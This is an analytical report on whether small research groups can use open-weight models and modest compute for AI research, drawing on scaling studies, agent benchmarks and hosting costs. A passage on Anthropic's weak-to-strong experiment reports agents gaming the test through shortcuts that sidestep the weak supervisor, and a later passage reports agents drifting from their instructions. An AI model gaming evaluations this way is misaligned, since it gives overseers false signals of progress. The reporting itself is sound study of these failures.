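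Patel and Han warn that the data gains could shrink in larger models. Careful filtering helps a small model because its capacity is limited, but a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Strict filtering may even hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that the developer must repeat it dozens of times. They also think the count undervalues better designs. The main contribution of these designs was to stop large runs from breaking down, which nobody could measure on a model small enough to train in half a day.

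Small groups can test data filters with little compute, and Ryan Greenblatt has observed that automated researchers could test many of them by trial and error. But a filter found this way may be more useful to people training small models than to a leading lab.

### What 809 models reveal about compute and skill

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked at finished models instead of running experiments. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each one's training compute and its score on the MMLU-Pro test. They then fitted this equation:

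log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log10(training compute) + release period + developer + remainder

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of a model's score to the share it missed. With a coefficient of 0.79, ten times the compute raises a model's score from 50% to about 69%. The release-period term measures progress shared across the field, the developer term measures a company's lasting advantage, or "secret sauce", and the remainder is specific to each model.

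Compute explained 32% of the differences in score across all the models, and 45% across the major developers' models. Depending on the models included, company effects explained 14% to 34% and shared progress 3% to 10%. Between 32% and 47% was specific to individual models.

At the frontier, compute mattered much more. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between them, while shared progress contributed a factor of 7.5. They attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute and conclude that developers without much compute will probably fall behind at the frontier.

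Small groups have better prospects below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell by a factor of 50, half of it from shared progress and half from company skill. With smaller developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. Some companies used their compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small developers did, and even within one company, a model near the top of the range was 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom. If a research-capable model could teach a small developer to work like the best of these companies, the gain might more than make up for having a tenth of the compute, at least for small models.

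That may be too hopeful, because "secret sauce" includes the use of teacher models. Microsoft had one of the largest company effects, at 60.5, and Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models as a leading example of training on synthetic data. Some of the apparent skill could therefore come from other models' compute.

The study is also limited in a more basic way on the question of small experiments, because it measures the compute in the final model, not the compute spent on finding the method. The regression can't distinguish a method discovered on one chip from one that took a thousand trial runs. The equation also gives each improvement the same multiplier at every scale, so it could misattribute a scale-dependent gain to compute. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in the benefit of extra compute over the period. That fits with Gundlach and colleagues' result, since the big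 change of slope came with the Transformer, years before the first of these models.

### Kaplan's account of recent Claude models

The study also leaves out reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

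Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That total includes post-training, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply there points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

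Kaplan's statement and the MIT study are compatible because they cover different years and Kaplan is describing a single company. Together they suggest that frontier progress used to come mainly from larger training runs and now comes more from better methods. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects that progress could speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

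Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so this is less encouraging for recipients with little compute than it sounds. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 112 million H100-hours, or $170 million to $340 million at the prices used earlier. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A lot of that pays for serving customers, but the training run would cost less than 1% of a year's spending at that rate. A lab with a tenth of Anthropic's budget could afford the run. It would have much more trouble affording the experiments Anthropic ran to learn how to do it, and Anthropic doesn't publish what it learned.

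Nobody outside Anthropic knows how large those experiments were. If the company found most of its improvements in many small trials, a poorer group could find some of them too, but not if they came from a few large trials. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress, partly to keep their model simple.

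### What a small group can test

The XLab and MIT scaling experiments are about pretraining, where testing a new design requires training a new model. Much other research starts from a finished model, so releasing open weights changes what a small group can test in that research.

| Kind of research | What a cheap test can settle | What still takes large compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tools around a model, such as prompts, search and memory | Whether the tool improves the released model | Many repeats of very long tasks |
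| Inference efficiency | Speed and quality on the released model | Changes that only a newly trained model can use |
| Data | Which filter or mixture suits a small model | Whether it also suits a large one |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning for a narrow subject, and comparisons on smaller models | Long reinforcement learning runs on the largest models |
| Architecture and pretraining | Gains that are the same at every size, and early signs of a steeper line | Confirmation, and faults that appear only on thousands of chips |

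A group can test improvements to tools and inference efficiency directly on a large model, so it doesn't have to extrapolate from small experiments. It needs enough chips to run the model, but not to train it. Epoch AI lists an estimate that a single enhancement made after pretraining usually helps as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30, compared with less than 2 for rotary embeddings or layer normalisation. Speed is particularly easy to check. In the original tests of multi-query attention, the time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, while training took about as long as before. But a group can't just switch on multi-query attention in a model trained without it, and checking that quality holds up takes further training.

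Post-training is a mixed case. Epoch AI notes that people could have thought of learning from human feedback and training for reasoning when GPT-2 was current, but that both would probably have been a waste of time on such a weak model. Releasing a strong model's weights lets a small group try ideas that only a leading lab could have tested a few years ago. Reinforcement learning still uses a lot of compute, however. Short runs can mislead here too, because better methods changed the slope of the training curve in a 2025 study that Epoch AI cites. Josephson adds that post-training research often uses smaller models but many experiments, and that XLab's results may not apply to it.

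Releasing a model's weights helps research on new architectures least. A group with few chips can use the downloaded model to propose a design, write the code and test it at several small sizes, but the group must then find someone with far more chips to confirm that the design works at large scale.

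## What AI agents achieve on small research budgets

Several experiments in 2026 gave AI agents about as much compute as a small group might afford, from one GPU for ten hours to 32 GPUs for five days. An agent here is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can write code, start training runs and decide what to try next. The software that runs this loop is called a harness. How much the agents achieved depended heavily on the task, and on some tasks they ran out of good ideas before they used up their compute.

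### Shaving seconds off a training run

In the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that produced the Muon optimizer, people compete to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. In an April 2026 note, METR classified the first 77 records and found four that the official history credits to an AI agent alongside a person. All four were fairly shallow improvements, but so were many of the human ones. One agent did notice that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Nobody disclosed how much compute these agents used or how many of their attempts failed, so it is hard to estimate from the records what an agent costs.

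METR ran its own agents on the speedrun and published the results in July 2026. It measures an agent by its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a human researcher would make equal progress on a problem. Agents tend to find the easy improvements quickly and then stall, so an agent is better value than a human only on budgets below its horizon. If an agent's horizon is $3,000, a group with $1,000 to spend would do better with the agent. A group with $20,000 would do better to hire a researcher, perhaps after using the agent to find the easy improvements.

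The measure depends on an estimate of what human progress costs. METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which had taken about 140 hours in total and added up to a 9.8% improvement. It also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record. METR settled on 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This could easily be too low, because METR left out around 500 hours that one of the two contributors had spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. That adds 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the six records took.

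Each agent started from the 78th record, a training run of about 86 seconds. It had continuous access to four H100 nodes (32 GPUs) and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on GPU time and its own inference. Training times vary a little from run to run, so METR repeated the promising solutions more than 40 times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two best, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, which METR equates to one or two human contributions.

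The horizon changes a lot with the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If METR underestimated the human effort, the agents were better value than the headline figures suggest. They still only saved about a second.

The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best agents' ideas good enough to merge, but these accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer particularly liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of data loading. Other changes were tricks that worked only for this exact target loss, such as freezing part of the network once the loss came within 0.001 of it. Most of the rest was "fiddling with knobs", which the maintainer considered less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 produced about 650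 variants of its solution, mostly different combinations of a few settings.

### From paying for labour to paying for chips

In most of METR's runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost. For the two human contributors METR interviewed, labour was the larger cost. They had set 25 records between them, and each had used about $3,000 to $4,000 worth of GPU time. That is $240 to $320 of GPU time per record, compared with roughly $3,600 of labour at METR's assumed wage. One of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and one worked mostly on a free GPU from Google Colab, an online coding service.

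Using an agent on this problem changed the work from more than 90% labour to mostly compute, which fits the argument that automated research favours whoever has the most chips. However, METR attributes much of the cost to its own harness, which gave the agents constant access to 32 GPUs. It expects that a better harness would be much cheaper, but doubts that a cheaper one would raise the largest speedup the agents could reach. A small group could therefore probably get most of the gain for well under $10,000, but the gain would still be about 1%.

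METR explains the stalling with an "apple-picking" model, in which an agent can reach only certain kinds of improvement. A second run on the same problem finds much less because the first has already found the improvements within reach. If that is right, a thousand small groups that download the same model and use it on the same public problem will mostly rediscover each other's results. They would gain more if each group applied it to a problem of its own.

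The test did not measure what people and agents can do together. METR would like to see an experiment on this but expects it to be hard to organise. It later estimated a speedup at Anthropic from people working alongside AI, but they had far more chips than any agent had in the speedrun.

### Post-training on one GPU

Agents have improved much faster at post-training small models. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a small base model (one without post-training), one H100 and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test, such as mathematics, coding or medical questions. The agent can choose its own data and training method but gets no starter code or human help, according to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page.

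With four base models and seven tests, a full evaluation takes 28 runs of at most 10 H100-hours each, or 280 H100-hours in total. The prices that Denain and Wu use work out at about $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour. At those prices, a run that uses its full 10 hours costs $15 to $30 in GPU time, and 28 such runs cost $420 to $840, not including the cost of running the agent.

In *Import AI 468*, Clark traces the best scores up to August 2026. The table also includes the result Moonshot AI reported for Kimi K3.

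| Agent | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Closed | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best in March 2026) | Closed | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 34.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 36.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 in the Locus harness (August 2026) | Closed | 44.7% |
| Developers' own post-trained models | – | 51.1% |

Every agent had the same limit of ten hours on one H100, so the rise from 9.9% to 44.7% came from better agents using the same experiment compute more effectively, though they may well have used more inference compute. This is some of the best evidence that a shortage of skilled labour, rather than of chips, can hold a small project back.

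The harness also affected the score. Locus, a harness made by the start-up Intology, raised the score of Opus 5 by 10.6 points, more than the 7.7-point gap between plain Opus 5 and Fable 5. A download of weights doesn't include a harness like this, but a harness is ordinary software, and a small group can write or improve one without training a model.

Kimi K3, an open model, scored slightly higher than plain Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the successors of the two models that did best in METR's NanoGPT study. Moonshot ran the test itself, but its figure for Fable 5, 41.4%, is close to Clark's 41.8%, so the two sets of results are probably comparable. METR's July results may therefore understate what a recipient can now do with a downloaded model.

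The 51.1% figure, usually called the human baseline, is the average score of the versions that the base models' own developers released. It isn't a like-for-like comparison with the agents' scores. According to the *PostTrainBench* leaderboard, training those versions usually took more than ten hours on one GPU, which puts the agents at a disadvantage. The agents also have an advantage, because they can train a separate model for each test, whereas the developers had to release one model that does everything reasonably well. An agent that scored above 51.1% would therefore not necessarily be able to do the developers' job. Clark guessed in August that an agent would pass that mark before the end of 2026.

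Agents improved much more here than on NanoGPT, probably partly because more obvious work was left. Untrained base models respond well to standard published methods, so an agent can get far by applying them. The NanoGPT speedrun also offered easy gains at first. METR estimates that its first 18 or so records, most of which borrowed known techniques, cost only about $200 of labour per 1% gain, compared with $2,500 later. Across all the records, a newly invented change took about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as one copied from elsewhere. METR's agents started near the end of this series of records, when fewer easy gains were probably left.

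But most small groups aren't trying to beat an optimised record. A group that wants a small model to do one job well may only need to apply known methods competently. Intology reports that Locus trained a model for Bubble, which makes tools for building apps without code. Intology says the model is now in use and makes about 2.8 times fewer errors than before, at 1/105 of the cost. Such a result can be worth a lot to a company even if it doesn't advance AI research.

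### What 4,000 more GPU-hours bought

Intology also built a variant, PostTrainBench+, that removes the limit of ten hours on one GPU. Clark reports that Locus scored 51.6% on it using more than 4,000 H100-hours, which would cost at least $6,000 to $12,000 at the same prices. Opus 4.8 scored 44.3%, and GLM 5.2, an open model from Z.ai, scored 42.7%.

This comparison doesn't quite show that an agent overtook human researchers once it had enough compute. Intology describes its result as a set of models that "collectively surpass" the official version of Qwen3-1.7B, which is only one of the four base models behind the 51.1% average, so the 51.6% and the 51.1% may not measure the same thing. The claim also compares several models with one.

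It is also unclear how much of Locus's lead came from its method. Clark gives the number of GPU-hours for Locus but not for Opus 4.8 or GLM 5.2. If those two used much less compute, the difference in compute could explain some or all of Locus's seven-point lead over Opus 4.8. The small gap between GLM 5.2 and Opus 4.8 is only suggestive for the same reason. If both had similar compute and harnesses, a group using GLM 5.2, the open model, would have scored only 1.6 points lower than one using Opus 4.8.

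Even if the compute was decisive, the amount was modest. A researcher with four H100s could supply 4,000 GPU-hours in about six weeks. A large lab could finish the same work in an afternoon on a thousand GPUs, and could run hundreds of such projects at once. But 4,000 GPU-hours is within reach of a well-equipped university group or a start-up willing to rent GPUs.

### Nine agents on a safety problem

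The clearest case of agents outperforming people on a small budget comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents study how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. This AI safety problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

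(score achieved − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

The score with correct labels is the strong model's score after training on the right answers. If the weak model gets 60% and the strong model would get 80% with correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has recovered half the gap, or 0.5.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code. They reached 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000 in compute and model access.

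The human work cost roughly as much as the agents' work, assuming two people worked eight hours a day for seven days. Those 112 hours would cost nearly $17,000 at the wage METR assumes. The agents recovered four times as much of the gap as the people did, but the comparison somewhat favours the agents because they could invent new methods while the people were tuning known ones.

A small group could do much of this. The agents trained two open Qwen models, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and each training run took less than two hours. The agents themselves ran on a closed model, but a group could try the same work with a downloaded one, at a cost that depends on what the group pays for hosting.

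A little human direction still helped the agents. When Wen and colleagues gave each one a different starting direction, the team tried a wider range of approaches, improved faster and finished with a higher score. Agents left to choose for themselves soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the strong model on its own answers.

Some of the agents' results also came from gaming the test. On the mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was often correct, so it could ignore the weak supervisor. On the coding questions, an agent worked out which solutions had come from the same model and which of those groups tended to be right. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to prevent shortcuts, and they based the headline result on the chat data because it was harder to cheat on. A small group that skipped this work could easily mistake this kind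 of shortcut for a discovery.

The methods the agents found were partly specific to the data they had worked on. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied it badly, and one attempt isn't enough to show whether such findings hold at large scale. A small group without access to those systems couldn't have run the test.

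### When nobody can score the answer

In each of these experiments, a computer could check an idea cheaply. A NanoGPT run takes under two minutes, so an agent can try hundreds of slightly different settings and keep whatever works. But METR points out that a lab may have to spend millions of dollars on training before it learns the true value of a change to a frontier model's pretraining. At that price, nobody can test 650 variants, and whoever chooses which one to test needs good judgement. This is a large part of why success on small tasks doesn't show that the same agent could advance frontier research. METR does expect some frontier research to be cheap to check, including work on post-training and inference efficiency.

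METR's newest tests suggest that current models are weakest at judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that publicly available models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models succeed about half the time at work that takes people up to 27 hours. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This weakness is a problem for anyone hoping to repeat Anthropic's experiment on other topics. Wen and colleagues conclude that once agents can propose and test ideas, the main bottleneck in alignment research becomes designing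 good evaluations for them to work towards.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested agents on whole research projects. The agents received the research questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. They had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute, which is also a small group's budget. They completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers.

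The agents misjudged what would be worth publishing, responded unimaginatively when a research design turned out to be flawed, and failed to abandon dead ends. They also drifted from their instructions and managed their resources poorly. Poor resource management would hurt a group with few chips most, since it has few to spare. A second model in a different harness failed in the same ways. Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges may have been harsher because they were comparing the agents' attempts with their own work. Still, most of the failures were failures of judgement, so a shortage of compute doesn't seem to explain the outcome. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reaches the same conclusion from early results on a separate Epoch AI test, InnovationEval, and answers the title's question with "No".

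For now, how much a small group gains from a downloaded AI agent depends largely on the group's members. People who can choose a worthwhile question, build a sound test for it and recognise a bogus result can hand much of the remaining work to an agent for a few thousand dollars. Many university groups fit that description better than a state with a new data centre and few experienced researchers, although such a state looked like one of the biggest winners when only compute was considered. The advantage of having skilled people would shrink as models get better at judgement, and METR's figures for NanoGPT and the scores on PostTrainBench show that other weaknesses have faded within a year.

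## What it costs to run a released model as a researcher

Most of the agents in those experiments ran on closed models, so the models' developers supplied the chips and the research teams paid by the token. A group that downloads a model has to find its own chips or pay someone who has them. Running a model the size of Kimi K3 takes at least one very expensive server.

### Fitting the weights into memory

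A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the chips' own fast memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits (half a byte) each. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, partly because each block of weights carries an extra scaling number, as the cloud company Hyperstack explains. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes at least 20 of them (1,560 ÷ 80 = 19.5). H100s usually come in servers of eight, so that means three servers, or 24 chips.

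Three servers are probably too few in practice, because the model also needs working memory for the text it is handling. A Hugging Face user reported running Kimi K3 on 16 H200s, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. The loaded weights took up about 1,644 gigabytes, and the software used at most 85% of each chip's memory for weights and stored text together. At that setting, the 24 H100s in three servers would provide only 1,632 gigabytes, which is less than the weights alone took up. Spheron, which rents out chips, uses 32 H100s in four servers.

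Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by the vLLM project, which makes a free program for running models, gives the minimum as eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or 16 B200s. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more for a service with many customers, according to the hosting company GMI Cloud.

Renters paid about $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). In late November, a B300 cost about $10.85 an hour to rent and a B200 $9.52 (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). The table applies these rates to each installation, assuming 730 hours a month.

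| Installation | Rent per hour | Rent per month | Does Kimi K3 fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 H100s (three servers) | $66 | $48,000 | The weights do, with too little room to work |
| 32 H100s (four servers) | $88 | $64,000 | Yes |
| 8 B300s (one server) | $87 | $63,000 | Yes, barely |
| 16 B200s (two servers) | $152 | $111,000 | Yes |

Prices vary a lot between suppliers. Amazon charges $6.88 for an H100-hour without a long commitment, according to IntuitionLabs. At that price, the four H100 servers would cost about $161,000 a month. Spheron offers eight B300s for $53.92 an hour, or $39,000 a month, on "spot" terms, under which a supplier can usually take the chips back at short notice. At the market rate, the cheapest working installation costs about as much as two or three human researchers at the $150 an hour METR assumes.

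### How many AI researchers fit on one server

In August, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis measured Kimi K3 on recorded coding-agent work. Its *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports that each chip handled 6,083 tokens a second while every user received 50, so a server of eight chips handles about 48,700. The server could support far fewer AI researchers than the roughly 970 you get by dividing 48,700 by 50, because the 48,700 includes the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, while the 50 includes only those it writes.

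An agent sends its whole history back to the model with each request, so the model reads far more than it writes. *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (Dubach, 2026) records a coding session of 115 requests in which the model read 13.64 million tokens and wrote 82,307, or 0.6% of the total. The host had already processed and stored nearly 95% of the tokens read. With the same mix of reading and writing, the server would write about 290 tokens a second, enough for six agents writing continuously.

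Research agents spend some of their time waiting for code to run and models to train. If they wait half the time, the server can support about a dozen agents, and if they wait nine-tenths of the time, it can support nearly 60. But storing the waiting agents' histories also takes memory, and the vLLM project's published settings for Moonshot AI's model go up to 56 simultaneous agent sessions on 16 GB200 chips, so 60 on eight B300s may be optimistic. Between six and a few dozen agents seems a fair estimate.

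This estimate is rough because it relies on one person's session and a well-tuned benchmark. Moonshot's own system reuses stored text for over 90% of its coding traffic, but Pipeshift's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3* warns that a newly installed cluster can't count on matching that rate.

Older chips perform much worse. The installation with 16 H200s had room for about 309,000 tokens of stored text. Dubach's requests averaged 119,000 tokens, so the chips' memory could have held the histories of only two or three such agents at once. The installation wrote 16.8 tokens a second for a single request, and 147 a second in total for 54 short requests running together. Even at the H100's price of $2.74 per chip-hour, which is probably too low for an H200, the higher rate costs $83 per million tokens written, compared with the $15 Moonshot charges.

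The user also had trouble getting the model to run. The version of vLLM they tried first loaded far too much data onto each chip, and a second program, SGLang, needed two fixes before it worked. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes the poor results on this generation of chips partly to the model's size but more to the fact that nobody had written the specially tuned code it needs. That could change, since an independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, sped up one part of the calculation on H100s, and the vLLM team checked and adopted the work within a day. AI agents may be able to write more of this code, which would especially help owners of old chips.

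### Buying the same model from a host

Dubach's session ran on a host's chips rather than a rented server and cost $7.18. For $1,000, a group could buy about 139 such sessions or rent the B300 server for eleven and a half hours.

A host can sell such small amounts because many customers share each copy of the model. The host loads the weights once and processes several requests together, which uses the chips far more efficiently than answering one at a time. Sharing is even more efficient when customers can accept slower output, as an agent working overnight usually can. On the SemiAnalysis benchmark, serving each user at 30 tokens a second cost about a quarter as much per token as serving them at 200.

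Whether a group should run its own copy depends on what it pays for chips and how busy it keeps them. At the benchmark's speed, a B300 server can complete nearly 13 sessions like Dubach's an hour. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a B300-hour at $2.26 for the largest cloud companies, which own their chips.

| Source of the B300s | Price per chip-hour | Cost per session on a full server | How busy the server must be to match $7.18 |
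|---|---|---|---|
| A large cloud company's own chips | $2.26 | $1.42 | 20% |
| Spot rental from Spheron | $6.74 | $4.22 | 59% |
| Market rent in late November | $10.85 | $6.80 | 95% |

Someone renting a server at the market rate would have to keep it busy almost around the clock to match the hosted price, and would still have to pay staff to maintain it. On cost alone, most small groups are therefore better off buying from a host. An organization with its own chips gets the same AI labour for about a fifth of the hosted price.

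That is an advantage for recipients with a lot of compute, but it lowers only part of the bill. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most of METR's runs, so cutting the rest by four-fifths would reduce the total by 8% to 24%.

A release also adds less for researchers who can already use closed models. Dubach estimates that the same traffic would have cost $11.96 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $23.92 with Claude Fable 5, though those models might have used more or fewer tokens. A university that could already buy access to Opus saves about 40% by using the released model. That saving matters more to a group that runs thousands of sessions, but the groups that gain most from the release are those that the closed labs won't serve.

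### Moonshot's shortage of chips

In July, Moonshot AI had the best open model in the world but too few chips to serve everyone who wanted to use it. It paused new subscriptions after requests over the previous 48 hours brought its computing clusters close to their limit, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026). The company reserved its capacity for existing subscribers and planned to reopen subscriptions gradually as it added capacity. Lambert noted at the time that it kept its paid API running.

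Publishing the weights let other companies supply the missing chips. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that a release can "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have built. Chan thinks American export controls on chips make open release more attractive to Chinese labs, though they aren't the only reason.

A start-up with no chips could use Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out, because other companies hosted it. This weakens the claim that only organizations with large stocks of chips can use a large open model. But a release doesn't add to the supply of chips, so hosts ran Kimi K3 on machines that could have run another model or a customer's experiments. When chips are scarce, the customers who pay most get them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from spring 2026, describes a 40% rise in H100 rents and gives heavier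 use of open models as one cause, alongside Anthropic's growth and large capital raises by AI labs. A popular release can therefore make experiments more expensive for small groups that rent chips.

### Long reasoning and many copies

Research costs more than the price of one session suggests if the best results take far more computation than one session uses. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) examines a shift from using more compute to train models to using more to run them. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or several copies can attempt the same problem. Ord cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves results about as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and that the gains often plateau after a few more tenfold increases.

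If most progress came this way, downloading the weights would give a recipient only part of the capability, because someone would still have to pay for the long reasoning every time. In Ord's example, each task needs 100 times as much inference compute, so a given set of chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. The server that could keep six researchers writing would then support one of them for about 6% of the time. Ord concludes that open-weight models would become somewhat less important, for good and for harm. An earlier version of the essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), made the same claim without the "somewhat".

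Ord also expects access to become less equal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a man on the street corner drink the same Coke, and said the era of such equal access to AI was over. By then, OpenAI was charging ten times as much for a higher tier.

Kimi K3 partly supports the argument. It reasons at length before answering, and the vLLM team warns that a low test score is more often due to answers being cut off than to answers being wrong. Recipients who limit the model's reasoning to save money get a weaker researcher than they would expect from the published scores.

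The effect on a small group depends on how many problems it has. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a research problem at each attempt, the attempts are independent and a computer can recognise a correct answer. The chance of success is 64% with 20 attempts and over 99% with 100. At $7.18 each, 100 attempts cost $718, which a small group can afford for one important problem. Doing the same for a thousand problems would cost $718,000. Ord makes a similar exception for misuse, since someone who wants very good results on just a few tasks can spend heavily on them. But attempts by the same model tend to fail in similar ways, as METR found when its agents stalled on NanoGPT, so the chance of success with 100 attempts would usually be lower than calculated here.

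A larger problem with applying Ord's conclusion to today's open models is that it depends on the underlying models improving slowly and on users supplying most of the extra inference compute. But labs can also use inference compute during training, by having a model reason at length and then training a successor to reach the same answers more directly. Ord thinks the implications of this are less clear. They are fairly favourable for users of open weights, because the developer has already paid for the reasoning and the download contains the results. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with its extra post-training, probably passes on some of this work, though its users still have to pay for the reasoning it does on their own problems.

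### Cheaper ways to run a model

A small group doesn't have to run the largest model. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 has 744 billion weights, which would take up 372 gigabytes at four bits each and fit on one server of eight H100s. Such a server costs about $22 an hour, or $16,000 a month. GLM 5.2 came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on PostTrainBench+, though perhaps with a different amount of compute. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report for SemiAnalysis, in *AgentX*, that MiniMax M3, which has 432 billion weights, runs on two B300s. They also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about 1.6 trillion weights but uses less than half as many per token as Kimi K3. Eight B300s handled 384 recorded agent sessions at once. A group that wants many competent assistants more than a few excellent ones would do better with a model like that than with Kimi K3.

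Compression helps less with Kimi K3 than with most models, because Moonshot already publishes the weights at about four bits each. Halving that to about two bits would shrink the model to roughly 780 gigabytes, which would take two H100 servers, but compressing weights that much usually makes a model less accurate. Older chips also lack the circuits to calculate directly in Kimi K3's four-bit format, so they have to convert the weights as they run, which slows them down.

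Rents haven't fallen steadily enough for a group to plan on lower prices. After the rise in spring, Runpod's price for an H100-hour went from $3.29 in August to $3.99 in October. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, yet EconoTimes recorded higher prices that week for the H100, H200 and B200. The cost per token can fall even when rents don't. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* shows Nvidia's GB300 handling twice as many tokens a second as the B200, at about two-thirds of the cost per token. Better software also helps. A small helper model, which predicts several tokens ahead for Kimi K3 to check together, raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second, and its makers released it free of charge.

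Renting for short bursts avoids paying for an idle server. A group could save up its work and run the B300 server at full capacity for one day, which would cost about $2,100 and cover some 300 sessions the size of Dubach's. Short rentals could become easier to find, since brokers say that some AI start-ups are quietly trying to rent out servers they don't need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*. Before work can begin, the group has to download the model, which takes about 20 minutes on a very fast connection of ten gigabits a second and three and a half hours at one gigabit. The H200 user's installation then needed 13 minutes to start. Bursts suit work that can run in parallel, such as writing training data or making many attempts at one problem, but they are a poor fit for a long project, where the agents have to see the results of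 one experiment before they can plan the next.

### What a host doesn't provide

A researcher who buys tokens from a host gets the model's answers but usually can't read or alter the numbers inside the model while it runs, which rules out most study of its internal workings. Like a closed lab, the host can see requests, change its terms, and ration access when chips are short. Dubach notes that running a private copy gives an organization control over where its data goes and how long anyone keeps it, although it doesn't automatically make the data secure.

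Retraining all of Kimi K3's weights takes far more memory than running the model. A common rule of thumb for full training is 16 bytes per weight, which comes to about 45 terabytes, or the memory of 560 H100s. Methods that need less memory train a small set of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged, but the chips still have to hold the whole model. When the weights came out, the vLLM team listed complete support for reinforcement learning on Kimi K3 as future work. Groups without hundreds of chips will mostly have to do this kind of research on smaller models.

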